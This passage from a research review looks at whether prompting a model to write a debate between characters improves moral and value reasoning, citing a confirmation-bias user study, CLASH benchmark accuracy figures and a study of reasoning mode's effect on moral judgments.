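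Each participant used both this system and a search system that showed balanced extracts from opposing viewpoints. The researchers recorded eye movements, asked participants to describe their thoughts afterwards, and measured their attitudes. The debates reduced confirmation bias more than the search system did and left people less convinced of their original beliefs. Participants were also more willing to read material that challenged them.

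Both systems presented opposing views, so the benefit probably came from more than balanced content. The exchange between characters, the chance to control the debate, or its novelty could have contributed. Weaker conviction isn't always an improvement, because a person's original belief may be well founded and a model can make up persuasive claims. Shi and colleagues also raise the risk of such errors.

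The study measured the reader's judgment, not the model's, and the two can differ. Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people more than they helped most of the weaker models acting as judges.

### Early commitment in dilemmas

Debate prompting should be most useful if models commit too early when they reason about values in a single voice. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models do this. It contains 345 long dilemmas, each with 11 descriptions of a character who has to judge a proposed action. In one dilemma, a bank teller enters a $100 check as $1,000 and pays the customer $900 too much. The bank can take the money back from the customer's account, which would protect the teller's job but ignore the customer's right to consent.

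Here the model had to predict what the character would think, which creates an answer key even though the dilemma has none. A character who cares about both considerations but puts one first should reach a clear yes or no. For a character who values them equally, the right answer is "Ambiguous". The models wrote reasoning in one voice before answering, and their accuracy was:

| Model | Character puts one value first | Character values both equally |
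|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 51.0% |

The last three are reasoning models, and newer versions have since replaced them. Except for Claude, reasoning models generally did better than non-reasoning models from the same family when one value came first, and worse when the values were tied. Checking one's work and reasoning backwards from a goal, which help in mathematics, helped less here. In many failed attempts, the model committed to an option early or too strongly.

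The models also had trouble with characters who changed their minds. When a character had moved from favouring one value to caring equally about both, GPT-5 described the earlier view correctly 97.5% of the time and the current one 59.9% of the time. So if Ines half persuades Walter in a debate, the model might treat his position as unchanged when it decides. But GPT-5 tended not to answer "Ambiguous" even when nobody had changed their mind, which could explain much of the drop.

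Lee and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer towards a value when they reasoned as a third party, although first-person framing worked better for some values, such as safety. This gives some support to assigning values to named characters, but the study didn't test whether a debate would counteract early commitment.

### The missing comparison

One search for work from 2026 found no study that compared a value debate written by a single model with direct questioning on the same dilemmas. In the nearest studies, no single model writes the whole debate. Anantaprayoon and colleagues used characters with opposed values, but in separate calls and mainly to train a model. They cite GVIC (2024), short for "gradual vigilance and interval communication", which uses debates between several agents for value alignment.

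The closest comparison on recent models tests ordinary reasoning, with each model answering in one voice rather than staging a debate. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning mode on or off. Reasoning barely changed the models' overall agreement with one another, which was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

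On 21 disputed scenarios, however, agreement without reasoning was only 0.08. Reasoning increased the average number of agreeing model pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Madur corrected for the number of tests. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they decided well. There is clearer evidence that reasoning improves stability, since it made three of the five models more consistent when the people in a scenario belonged to different demographic groups.

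In all five models, reasoning changed the verdict less often than it changed the ethical framework the model named. For example, a model might defend the same decision first by its consequences and later by a duty. A researcher who counted new arguments could mistake this for a change in the decision.

Easy scenarios would therefore be a poor test of debate prompting, since models tend to reach the same verdict on them anyway. A better test would use disputed cases, including some in which the values are evenly balanced, as in CLASH. The same model would answer each case directly, by reasoning in one voice, and by writing a debate of similar length. It would repeat each method several times, with the case worded in different ways. Researchers could then apply the first four measures. Measuring later approval would require real decisions, such as those of people who post their dilemmas online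 before they act and are willing to report months later what happened.
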